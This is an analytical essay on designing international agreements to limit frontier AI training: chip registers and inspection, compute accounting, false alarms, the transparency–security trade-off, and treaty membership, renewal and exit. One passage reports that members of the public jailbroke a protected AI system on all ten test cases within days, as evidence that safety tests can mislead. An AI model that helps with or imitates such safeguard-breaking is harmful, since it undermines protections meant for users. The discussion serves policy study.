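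Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that governments could set up a register of chip owners and locations in less than a year. Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, look for a random sample of the registered chips and install cameras to make sure none left. New chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, so inspectors could track them from the factory. The millions of chips already sold would be much harder to register.

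Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across several sites. Satellites would still help find large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect facilities with the power of about 10,000 H100s or more, but do much worse with smaller ones. Even a facility with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a state tried to hide it.

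Chips could eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay in its reply would show the farthest it could be from each server. Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years off, because existing chips probably could not withstand tampering by a capable state. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes simpler substitutes. An auditor could direct a live video tour of a data centre, which is relatively established, or ask the owner at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which is new. Governments could test both methods while enforcing export controls, before relying on them for an AI agreement.

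*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, in which inspectors would take sample chips apart and watch constantly for deception, are not yet feasible.

### Checking what the chips did

Even if inspectors had counted every chip, they would not know what the chips were being used for. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which each data centre logs its jobs and inspectors confirm enough entries to show that the chip-hours left unconfirmed are too few for a forbidden training run.

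Inspectors could confirm an entry by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results. This requires the developer's code and data, so they would need a computing facility that both sides trusted not to leak them. No such facility exists for rival states, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

Outside measurements would reveal less about the developer's work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the electric current supplied to a chip could expose undeclared work running alongside a declared job. The best detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within about three seconds, when it had a complete reference for the declared job. This controlled test does not show how well the method would work against a state that had months to study it. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around most technical checks until researchers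 develop them much further and do much more adversarial testing.

Inspectors could also limit what chips can do. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think operators could arrange this with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see any code.

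### Protecting whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready because they need no new technology. The hard part is letting employees speak safely when their own government may be watching them.

They propose that the inspectorate secure a building near the workplace. The employer would regularly send all the relevant staff there for visits of equal length, so that attendance would not reveal who had spoken. During the visit, employees could check the parts of the official declaration that concerned their work. Even someone who knew nothing about a secret project might notice that the declared number of chips or purpose of a job was wrong.

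Employees would also need a reason to take the risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The inspectorate could pay only for allegations it had independently confirmed, to discourage people from inventing them. Nobody knows how well this would work against a government that chose loyal staff and told each of them very little.

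Most monitoring methods available now depend on people entering buildings, reading records and questioning staff. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because extra access can often make up for missing technology. But this reliance on access would make a regime set up soon more intrusive than one set up after several years of research.

### What false alarms do to commitment

Suppose an agreement has ten members, inspectors check each one every quarter for five years, and all ten comply throughout. If each of the 200 checks has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly indicating a violation, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

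| False-alarm rate per check | Average number of false alarms in 200 checks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2% |

The damage depends on how members respond. Under the grim trigger in Fearon's model, a single apparent defection ends cooperation permanently. With ten members and a 1 per cent error rate, the chance of a false alarm is about 33 per cent a year. In the earlier example with δ = 0.7, states stopped cooperating once the yearly risk of collapse passed about 29 per cent. The risk here is above that threshold, so states could abandon an agreement that everyone was keeping, because they expected a false alarm to end it soon.

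False alarms also make true ones less convincing. Suppose one of the 200 checks falls on a real violation and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching it. On average they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and about two false ones, so more than two thirds of their accusations would be wrong. A guilty member could then plausibly claim that it had been falsely accused too.

An independent second check before any accusation would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. It would also cut the chance of confirming the real violation from 90 to 81 per cent, if the second check was as sensitive as the first. The false-alarm rate would fall by less if some oddity at a site misled both checks.

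The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses a similar rule, raising an alarm only after it flags three out of five consecutive readings. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of readings while a chip was doing a common kind of declared work, but raised no false alarms for that work on the day of the test.

Members therefore need responses short of punishment. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then concentrate their checks on the suspicious site, then request more intrusive access than the rules normally allow. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the member switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. The other members could also impose a partial penalty, to stop a state from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

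These steps may take too long for an AI agreement. A request for clarification might take weeks, which could be much longer than the breakout time. Inspectors might have to ask for a pause much earlier than they would like, at great cost to an innocent operator. Members would probably accept this more readily if the agreement compensated operators the investigation cleared.

Someone must also settle disputes over findings. Otherwise each government would decide for itself, and one that already wanted to leave could use a false alarm as an excuse. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions used in arms control, where experts from the parties discuss ambiguous evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

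The Chemical Weapons Convention illustrates the risk of relying on drastic measures. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected member has no right to refuse. No member has ever made such a demand, probably in part because it would amount to a public accusation.

### Why intrusive inspection is hard to accept

More thorough inspection would reduce missed violations and false alarms, but governments often refuse it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but if they see too much, the inspecting state may learn how to defeat the state it is inspecting, and may prefer to use that knowledge instead of keeping the agreement.

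In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability λ (lambda). If it does not succeed, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ (tau). The first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is the value the agreement creates, and therefore the most the state can lose by being caught. G is its gain from arming successfully, compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. As before, δ is the weight it gives to the next period. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, which the other state discovers either by detecting the attempt or by seeing it succeed. The right side is the expected gain.

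Suppose that δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 6 and k = 0.1. If cheating has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors must have at least a 43 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 30 per cent, they need at least a 78 per cent chance. Suppose also that monitoring with more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces. Any chance of detection between 43 and 60 per cent would then suit both sides when cheating has a 20 per cent chance of success, but no level would suit both when it has a 30 per cent chance.

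Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the parties could add as many inspectors as they needed. In their account, fear of cheating prevents agreements only because inspection also reveals information that can endanger the inspected state.

Iraq is their starkest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was still hiding something.

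Other governments avoided the problem by limiting only what they could see from outside. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to observe. They did not limit armies or air forces, which they would have needed inspectors to monitor. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

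While negotiating the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded it could not accept them itself. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspections at far fewer places. At the Soviet missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but does not prove it caused most of the failures. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because governments refuse the inspections that would satisfy them. Their claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 without the trade-off is harder to accept, because it assumes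 American leaders would have stopped once inspectors had reassured them.

The theory mainly explains why states fail to reach agreements, but the conditions for reaching one must also hold for as long as it lasts. A member that was comfortable with inspectors when it joined may become less comfortable with them after its relations with their home governments worsen, or after it moves military work into a building they visit.

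### What inspectors could learn about AI

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for activities that are small, fast, spread over many sites and similar to civilian ones, especially if other secrets are kept in the same place. Frontier AI fits much of this description. Its data centres are large, but they may hold several kinds of secret, and the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model.

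The most valuable secrets are probably model weights, the numbers that a developer produces by training a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to test models without possessing them. For example, the developer could load its model onto a secure cluster that both parties have examined. The inspectors would load their tests, and only a short result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", would come out.

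Confidential Computing, a security feature on some existing chips, is meant to offer similar protection. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that capable states could defeat current versions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead places the monitoring where a data centre connects to the outside world, so the two sides would not have to agree on a trustworthy chip.

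Secure testing would not remove the weaknesses of model evaluations. The sensor at the missile factory could rely on a physical difference between two missiles that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable measurement that all experts would accept as evidence of whether a system will cause harm.

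Trade secrets are harder to protect than model weights, because an inspector can remember an idea. AI Frontiers nevertheless proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies and read their messages, code and records of computer use. It argues that the inspectors would learn little that their governments could not already obtain, because employees change jobs and publish research, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks.

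This reply is reasonable as long as security is poor. But Scher and Thiergart say that work on protecting model weights from theft should start early, since a state could otherwise steal a model instead of training one. The better developers protect their work, the more a rival would gain from having inspectors inside. A government would also distinguish between losing some secrets to spies and handing over nearly all of them by treaty.

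Military computing is the hardest case, and the poor security of private companies does little to justify inspecting it. Governments have sometimes left military sites out of monitoring agreements. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission, arguing that access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets. An AI agreement that exempted military data centres would leave a much larger gap, since their chips could train a frontier model from start to finish. Members might agree to declare these sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear bases, and to let inspectors count the chips and restrict their connections without reading any code.

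A neutral inspectorate could reduce the risk by reporting only whether each member was complying. It would have to convince members that no government had placed spies on its staff, which the UN inspectors in Iraq could not do.

### Why the task gets harder

Even if members solved these problems for a ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the problems would return, because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it fell threefold each year, the threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep preventing the same capability. After three years, the threshold would be about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP (10²⁵/3³).

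| Years after the start | Threshold (FLOP) | H100s that could reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 3,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 430 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 140 |

The last column again assumes 10¹⁵ useful operations per second for each chip. The threefold rate is also an assumption. Halving the threshold each year would bring it to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ after three years, and a fivefold yearly fall would bring it to 8 × 10²². Koopmanschap and Barten agree on the direction but do not estimate a rate. They add that newer chips will fit the same compute into smaller facilities, and that better distributed training methods will let developers spread it more widely.

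Satellites cannot reliably find even 3,900 chips, the initial threshold, so members would depend on chip records and informants from the start, and more so each year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspection of known chips to keep working as the threshold falls, because inspectors monitor each chip individually, but its cost would rise as more organisations became capable of a violation. They cite 2023 estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Many of these contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to find out which do.

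More sites would also mean more false alarms. If the ten members in the earlier example had 20 sites each, and inspectors checked every site each quarter, they would make 4,000 checks in five years. The same 1 per cent error rate would produce about 40 false accusations instead of two. Some of the accused would be universities and small companies that the agreement did not cover when their governments joined, and they would become new domestic opponents of it.

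Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. They propose verifying only systems near the frontier, which would give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Inspectors could then keep monitoring the largest clusters and stop monitoring smaller ones. Such a regime would be easier to sustain, but a state that feared a particular capability would lose its protection once that capability became cheap enough to develop on smaller clusters. Before joining, members would need to agree on whether the goal was to block certain capabilities indefinitely or to delay their spread.

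Members could also restrict research into more efficient training, to slow the fall in the computing power that training requires. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half of the technical innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop. No known method could find every cluster of that size. Confirming that an idea works at full scale takes many more chips, so inspectors would still have some chance of noticing that stage. To find the earlier work, inspectors would need measures such as reviews of research code, resident auditors and monitoring software on researchers' computers. These would expose the methods that developers most want to keep secret, so members might refuse the research restrictions, even though they would make the rest of the agreement easier to monitor.

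## Membership, benefits, duration and exit

If an AI agreement's thresholds kept falling, it would cover more sites and face more opposition. Its founders could not foresee most of the resulting disputes, but they could decide in advance who may join, what members receive, how long the agreement lasts and how a member may leave. Many terms that would attract members would also make the agreement less binding.

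### Who has to be inside

A small group is easier to assemble and monitor. A group of two has one pair of governments that must trust each other, a group of ten has 45 pairs, and a group of 190, roughly the membership of the NPT, has almost 18,000. Even with a common inspectorate, each member has to judge whether the others will stay. Evidence on sanctions also favours small groups, since Early and Spice found that only the two smaller organisations in their study restrained their members.

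In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), a study of treaty withdrawal, the legal scholar Helfer cites a strategy that Downs and other political scientists proposed. The states most committed to a goal start alone and admit less committed states later, so the founders can set stricter rules than a large, mixed group would accept. For frontier AI, though, the most committed states may have no frontier developers to restrain.

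Leaving out capable states also gives the members a reason to quit. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences in the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. The United States withdrew in 2002. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements end, recalls that President George W. Bush cited a danger from outsiders rather than a Russian violation. He said the treaty hindered protection against attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. A treaty with a very large membership can also lack the states that matter. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. India and Pakistan have since tested nuclear weapons, and most governments believe Israel has them too.

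Requiring every capable state to join before an agreement takes effect would give each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Several have not, including the United States and China, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. An AI agreement that only the United States and China had to ratify would face less of this risk. If the next developer needed perhaps a couple of years to catch up, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the two countries would have about that long to bring in the rest.

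The draft treaty would let nearly every state join, but the United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council that could amend the agreement by consensus. Other parties could recommend amendments but not block them. This would keep decisions quick, but by joining, countries such as France or India would be agreeing to accept future rules written by two rivals. The council could admit other powerful states, though each new member would gain a veto.

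### Benefits that a leaver would lose

An agreement could also give its members something of value, such as AI chips, cheap computing time or access to advanced models. Fearon's model shows when this would help to keep them. In the earlier example, a state with δ = 0.7 left once the temptation, T, had risen to 9, because its threshold had become 0.75. Suppose that membership now brings an extra benefit, b, in every round. A defector still receives it in the round in which it cheats, but loses it afterwards. The payoffs from cooperating and from cheating both rise by b, while the punishment payoff does not, so the condition for staying becomes

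δ ≥ (T − R)/(T + b − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and b = 1, the threshold falls to 6/9, or about 0.67, and the state stays. If the state can keep the benefit after defecting, its punishment payoff also rises by b, so b cancels out, the threshold returns to 0.75, and the state leaves. A benefit that can't be withdrawn may persuade a government to join, but it gives the government no extra reason to stay.

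Civil nuclear assistance shows that benefits can be hard to take back. The NPT promises its members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and supplier governments hoped that countries dependent on foreign reactors and fuel would not risk losing them. India, which never joined the treaty, had promised Canada that it would use a Canadian research reactor only for peaceful purposes, but it used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor, the plutonium and the engineers it had trained.

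Fuel was easier to withhold, but India could still get it from another country. The United States had agreed to supply uranium for a power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai. A 1978 American law barred nuclear exports to countries that refused inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and India refused. France took over as the supplier in 1982.

The benefits of an AI agreement would differ in how much of them a state keeps after it leaves. A government that has copied a model's weights or learned a training method keeps it for good. Access to computing time on another country's servers ends when the host closes the account. A departing state keeps the chips it has but may be unable to replace them as they age.

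The main benefit in the draft by Scher and colleagues is permission to keep using AI chips under supervision, which they compare to the IAEA's inspection of civilian nuclear plants. They describe several ways to make this permission revocable, although their draft adopts none of them. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that can permanently shut the clusters down. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips that let the chips work only while several governments keep approving them. Members could also put their most important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement.

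A cautious government would hesitate to depend on chips that others could easily switch off. Foreign officials might disable them during a dispute over trade or territory, and hackers might learn to disable them too. Requiring several governments to agree to a shutdown would reduce this risk, but an ally of a departing state could then block the shutdown. If chips instead stopped working unless every licensing government renewed its approval, any one of those governments could disable a compliant member's chips by failing to renew.

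Generous benefits could also shorten breakout time, because a country that joined to obtain 50,000 chips could later use them to break the rules. The incentive would be weakest for the United States, which has little need for other members' computing power. China wants advanced chips, but American officials would have to be willing to supply their main rival.

Members could not withhold the most important benefit, safety from other countries' dangerous AI systems, from a state that left. Helfer points out that whether members can exclude a former member from a treaty's benefits depends on whether those benefits spill over to outsiders. Safety does spill over, because a state that left would still gain from the restraint of every state that stayed.

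### Fixed terms and renewals

Most international agreements end on a set date. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, reports that in a random sample of agreements registered with the UN, more than 80 per cent of those on economic matters and just over half of those on the environment had a finite duration. A government that is unsure how an agreement will turn out can promise more if it knows when the promise will end.

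Much depends on what happens if a monitoring regime's members cannot agree when its initial term ends. The NPT took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, after which its members were to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. They did not have the option of ending it, and because the decision needed only a majority, no single government could veto it.

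In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent without a formal vote. States without nuclear weapons used the occasion to win promises from the states that had them, including one to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by 1996. Arab governments obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

These states had less to bargain with afterwards. The Middle East still has no such zone, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. This is the best argument for periodic renewal, which lets weaker members demand that stronger ones keep their commitments. But the treaty survived both failures, whereas it might well have lapsed in 2015 if it had required renewal by consensus every five years.

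New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It took effect in 2011 for ten years, and the two governments extended it by five years in early 2021, shortly before the deadline. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, so keeping binding limits would have required a new treaty at a time of very poor relations.

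The governments paused the inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, so the inspections had stopped before the expiry date. The expiry removed the legal arrangement under which inspectors could have returned, as inspectors did for a time in Iran in 2025.

The European Union gave its economic sanctions on Russia a much shorter term. From 2014 the member governments had to renew them unanimously every six months. They did so for more than a decade, so a commitment can survive frequent renewal. But each deadline let a reluctant government demand concessions in exchange for its vote. In January 2025 Hungary held up the renewal until it received assurances about energy supplies. That December the EU used emergency powers to keep about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets frozen without six-monthly renewals, so that no single government could release the money by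 withholding its vote.

The two AI proposals differ on duration. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The draft by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years.

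| Arrangement | If members cannot agree | Whom deadlock favours |
|---|---|---|
| NPT since 1995 | It continues | Members that want to keep it |
| New START's one extension | It ends | Either party, if it wants to be free of the limits |
| EU economic sanctions on Russia | They end within six months | Any one government that wants to lift them |
| Finke's proposal | It ends after five years | Parties that want to resume development |
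| Draft by Scher and colleagues | It continues | The United States or China, if either wants to keep the limits |

A government that wanted to resume large training runs could refuse to extend the agreement under Finke's proposal, but under the permanent draft it would have to withdraw openly and take the blame. A permanent agreement, however, would let a government that was behind in AI hold back a rival by keeping the limits in place after the danger had passed.

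A fixed end date has further drawbacks. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing for its end, and that interested parties would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. In Fearon's model, a known end date can cause cooperation to break down from the start, though the chance of renewal makes the end less certain.

Founders could give different parts of an agreement different durations. For example, inspections and the chip register could continue indefinitely, while limits on training would expire unless members renewed them. If the limits lapsed, governments would still know what other members were building and could restore restrictions more quickly. Governments would also find it easier to accept a permanent duty to report than a permanent ban.

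An agreement of unlimited duration would still leave some vetoes in place. At the World Trade Organization, the loser of a trade dispute cannot block a ruling alone, because the ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. But appointing appeal judges requires consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals. An AI inspectorate with a permanent mandate could fail in the same way if one member could block its budget or the choice of its chief inspector.

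### When to relax the limits

Governments might find indefinite limits easier to accept if they knew what would end them. But Finke examined arms-control and environmental agreements, including the NPT and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

A good condition would track the actual risk from AI and leave no doubt about whether members had met it. These aims conflict because progress in safety is hard to reduce to a clear test. Finke would rank accuracy first, members' freedom to act on their own judgement second, and ease of verification third.

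Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and a consensus that their methods would work on far more capable systems. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

A council of experts could judge whether researchers had made enough progress, but governments might not accept its verdict. One government might care most about mass unemployment and another about losing control of AI. Even governments that agreed with the council on the facts might want to take more or less risk than it would.

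A measurable test would leave less room for argument, but its result could be wrong. Finke describes one in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Members that had raised their limits because of the earlier result would have acted too soon.

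Waiting for a period without AI accidents would be weaker still. A good record with restricted systems is little evidence that more powerful ones are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. One database attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors.

Finke therefore proposes to settle the conditions later. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before accepting binding cuts in harmful chemicals in the Montreal Protocol two years later. An AI agreement would instead impose its limits at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

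The proposal gives researchers time to learn, but under a five-year term, parties that wanted to resume development would gain by rejecting every set of conditions until the agreement ran out. Finke mentions a possible remedy in which a chosen subset of the parties could approve the move to the next phase. Another would be to keep the existing limits in force until the parties agreed on conditions.

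Members could also relax the limits in steps, as Finke expects them to. If the compute limit rose each time researchers met a safety condition, members would have something to gain by staying, and inspectors could watch the effect of each increase before the next.

### What easy exit costs

A right to leave insures governments against a bad bargain, which, in Helfer's account, makes them willing to promise more at the start. A strict exit clause discourages states that are not serious from joining, but once the treaty is in force, the clause can turn a dissatisfied member into a habitual violator because the member has no acceptable way to leave.

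The evidence suggests that states sometimes prefer agreements that are slower to leave. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements and found longer notice periods where members had more reason to cheat. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, examined 619 environmental agreements, mainly using data from 2004 to 2014. They found that states were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, perhaps because these also protect them from other members leaving suddenly.

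Few environmental agreements have such long periods, which makes the finding less certain. It may also not apply to AI. Peacock and colleagues observe that 24 months' notice burdens a government little more than 12, but in frontier AI, an extra year under the limits could put a country a generation or more behind a competitor.

Smaller states have a particular reason to want a way out of an organisation in which others can outvote them and change the rules against them. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, found that organisations created between 1945 and 2014 were more likely to have exit clauses if they took decisions by majority or weighted vote than if they required unanimity.

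In their model, membership is initially worth θ (theta) to a weak state, and the powerful members can later adopt a policy that reduces that value by x. A state that can leave freely will do so once x exceeds θ, so if θ = 3, the powerful members can impose a loss of up to 3 without driving it out. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that left would have to give up its AI chips. If that were a loss of 5 to the weak state, the powerful members could impose a loss of up to 8 before it preferred to leave. A government that foresaw this might refuse to join an agreement that two other countries could rewrite.

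Banning exit does not stop a determined state from leaving. Indonesia left the UN in 1965, although the UN Charter has no exit clause, and several Eastern European countries had walked out of UN agencies in the 1950s. Helfer notes that they came back within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation. The absence of an exit clause made it easier for them to return.

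A temporary ban on withdrawal can outlast a government that wants to leave. Under the Paris Agreement, members could not give notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and the notice period was then a year. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only in November 2020, and the next president brought the country back. The rules therefore limited its absence to 107 days (Huikuri 2023), though they did not make its government follow the agreement in the meantime. By Trump's second term the initial ban had lapsed, so his second withdrawal took only a year.

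Some treaty duties can continue after a state leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments in energy for 20 years after a member withdraws. An AI agreement could similarly require a former member to keep reporting on chips it acquired while it was a member. That duty would be harder to enforce than the energy treaty's, because energy investors can take a former member to arbitration, whereas inspectors would need its permission to enter a building.

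### A cheaper alternative to leaving

A state under temporary pressure might not need to leave if it could suspend some of its obligations. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) analyses escape clauses, which let states do this without breaching the agreement. For example, world trade rules let a government protect a struggling industry from imports for a while, but it must compensate the exporters or face equivalent trade barriers.

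The price of using the clause determines whether it works. In an invented example, staying in the agreement is worth 10 to a government in the long run. In a given year, domestic pressure makes breaking the rules worth 1, 4 or 12. The government can comply, pay to use the escape clause and remain a member, or break the rules and lose its membership:

| Cost of the escape clause | Pressure of 1 | Pressure of 4 | Pressure of 12 |
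|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| 3 | Complies | Escapes | Escapes |
| 15 | Complies | Complies | Leaves |

If the penalty for using the escape clause is 0.5, the government never complies, and if it is 15, the government leaves when the pressure is greatest. At 3, it complies in years when pressure is low and remains a member throughout. Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because a government that can get relief later has less reason to fight over the original terms. This eases the problem Fearon identified with long-lasting deals.

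A government can remove a tariff after a year, but it cannot undo a training run, and a forbidden run might take little more than a day. Rosendorff and Milner note that the American–Soviet agreements limiting strategic arms had no escape clause. An AI agreement could still have one for duties that a member can safely suspend and later resume. For example, a government might be allowed to close a building to inspectors for a month if the chips inside stayed switched off under seal and the government accepted extra inspections afterwards.

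### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke's proposal and that of Scher and colleagues would both let a member withdraw if extraordinary events had put its vital interests at risk. Finke would require four months' notice, and Scher and colleagues would require twelve. Most international organisations require between six months and a year, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who advise the remaining members to use the notice period to negotiate.

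Finke bases a four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts to build a data centre. The members must be free to respond before that country catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free of the agreement by the time the centre opened. About 28 per cent of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied had notice periods of four months or less.

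Scher and colleagues would require a member that is leaving to cooperate with inspectors during its twelve months' notice, to show that it could not build dangerous AI after its departure. It would also have to move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places the Executive Council approved, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build forbidden systems, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

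This goes much further than an ordinary exit clause. Helfer explains that a state that lawfully leaves a treaty normally escapes the treaty's penalties for violations. Scher and colleagues point to the UN sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT, but acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.

The proposals look very different when their notice periods are compared with breakout time. Under Finke's terms, a state that left could keep its data centres. With 100,000 H100s running at the optimistic rate used earlier, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks. The other members would therefore have about four and a half months' warning, nearly all of it from the notice period. They could use that time to negotiate or prepare their own training runs, but it would hardly be long enough to build new data centres.

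Under the terms proposed by Scher and colleagues, a withdrawing state that complied would have no large clusters left after a year. It would then have to persuade unwilling countries to sell it chips or develop its own chip industry, which could take many years. A state that ignored the terms could expel the inspectors on the first day and keep its chips. Its breakout time would again be days or weeks, so the twelve-month notice period would not protect the other members. They would at least know immediately that it was in breach, and could respond without waiting for the notice to expire.

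The clause would therefore work best against countries that import their chips and could not resist pressure from the other countries. If the United States or China left, it is hard to imagine it handing over its data centres, or the other attacking a nuclear-armed rival to enforce the rule.

Finke's case for a short notice period also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's progress. If they tracked chip sales well, they would learn of the threat before construction began and could accept a longer notice period. They could also agree in advance to raise their limits together once inspectors confirmed that an outsider was close to passing them. A member that felt threatened could then respond without leaving, and the inspections would continue.

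### Domestic law and money

Even when a treaty makes a government wait between giving notice and leaving, the government may be able to give notice quickly, but national law can slow that decision. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) refers to 39 countries whose constitutions require the legislature's approval for leaving some or all treaties. In 2016, South Africa's government gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked the notice in March 2017, before it could take effect.

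American law offers less protection. When Helfer wrote his earlier article, the conventional view, though disputed by some lawyers, was that a president could withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding presidents to withdraw the United States from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, but it is uncertain whether the courts would enforce it against a president.

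When a state gives notice that it is withdrawing from a treaty, other governments normally accept the notice without asking whether it was lawful under that state's own laws. An AI treaty could change this by making a notice valid only if it came with proof of the legislature's approval. This would constrain some members more than others. China's legislature follows the Communist Party's leadership, so requiring its consent would add little delay. American negotiators might therefore object to a rule that mainly constrained their own president.

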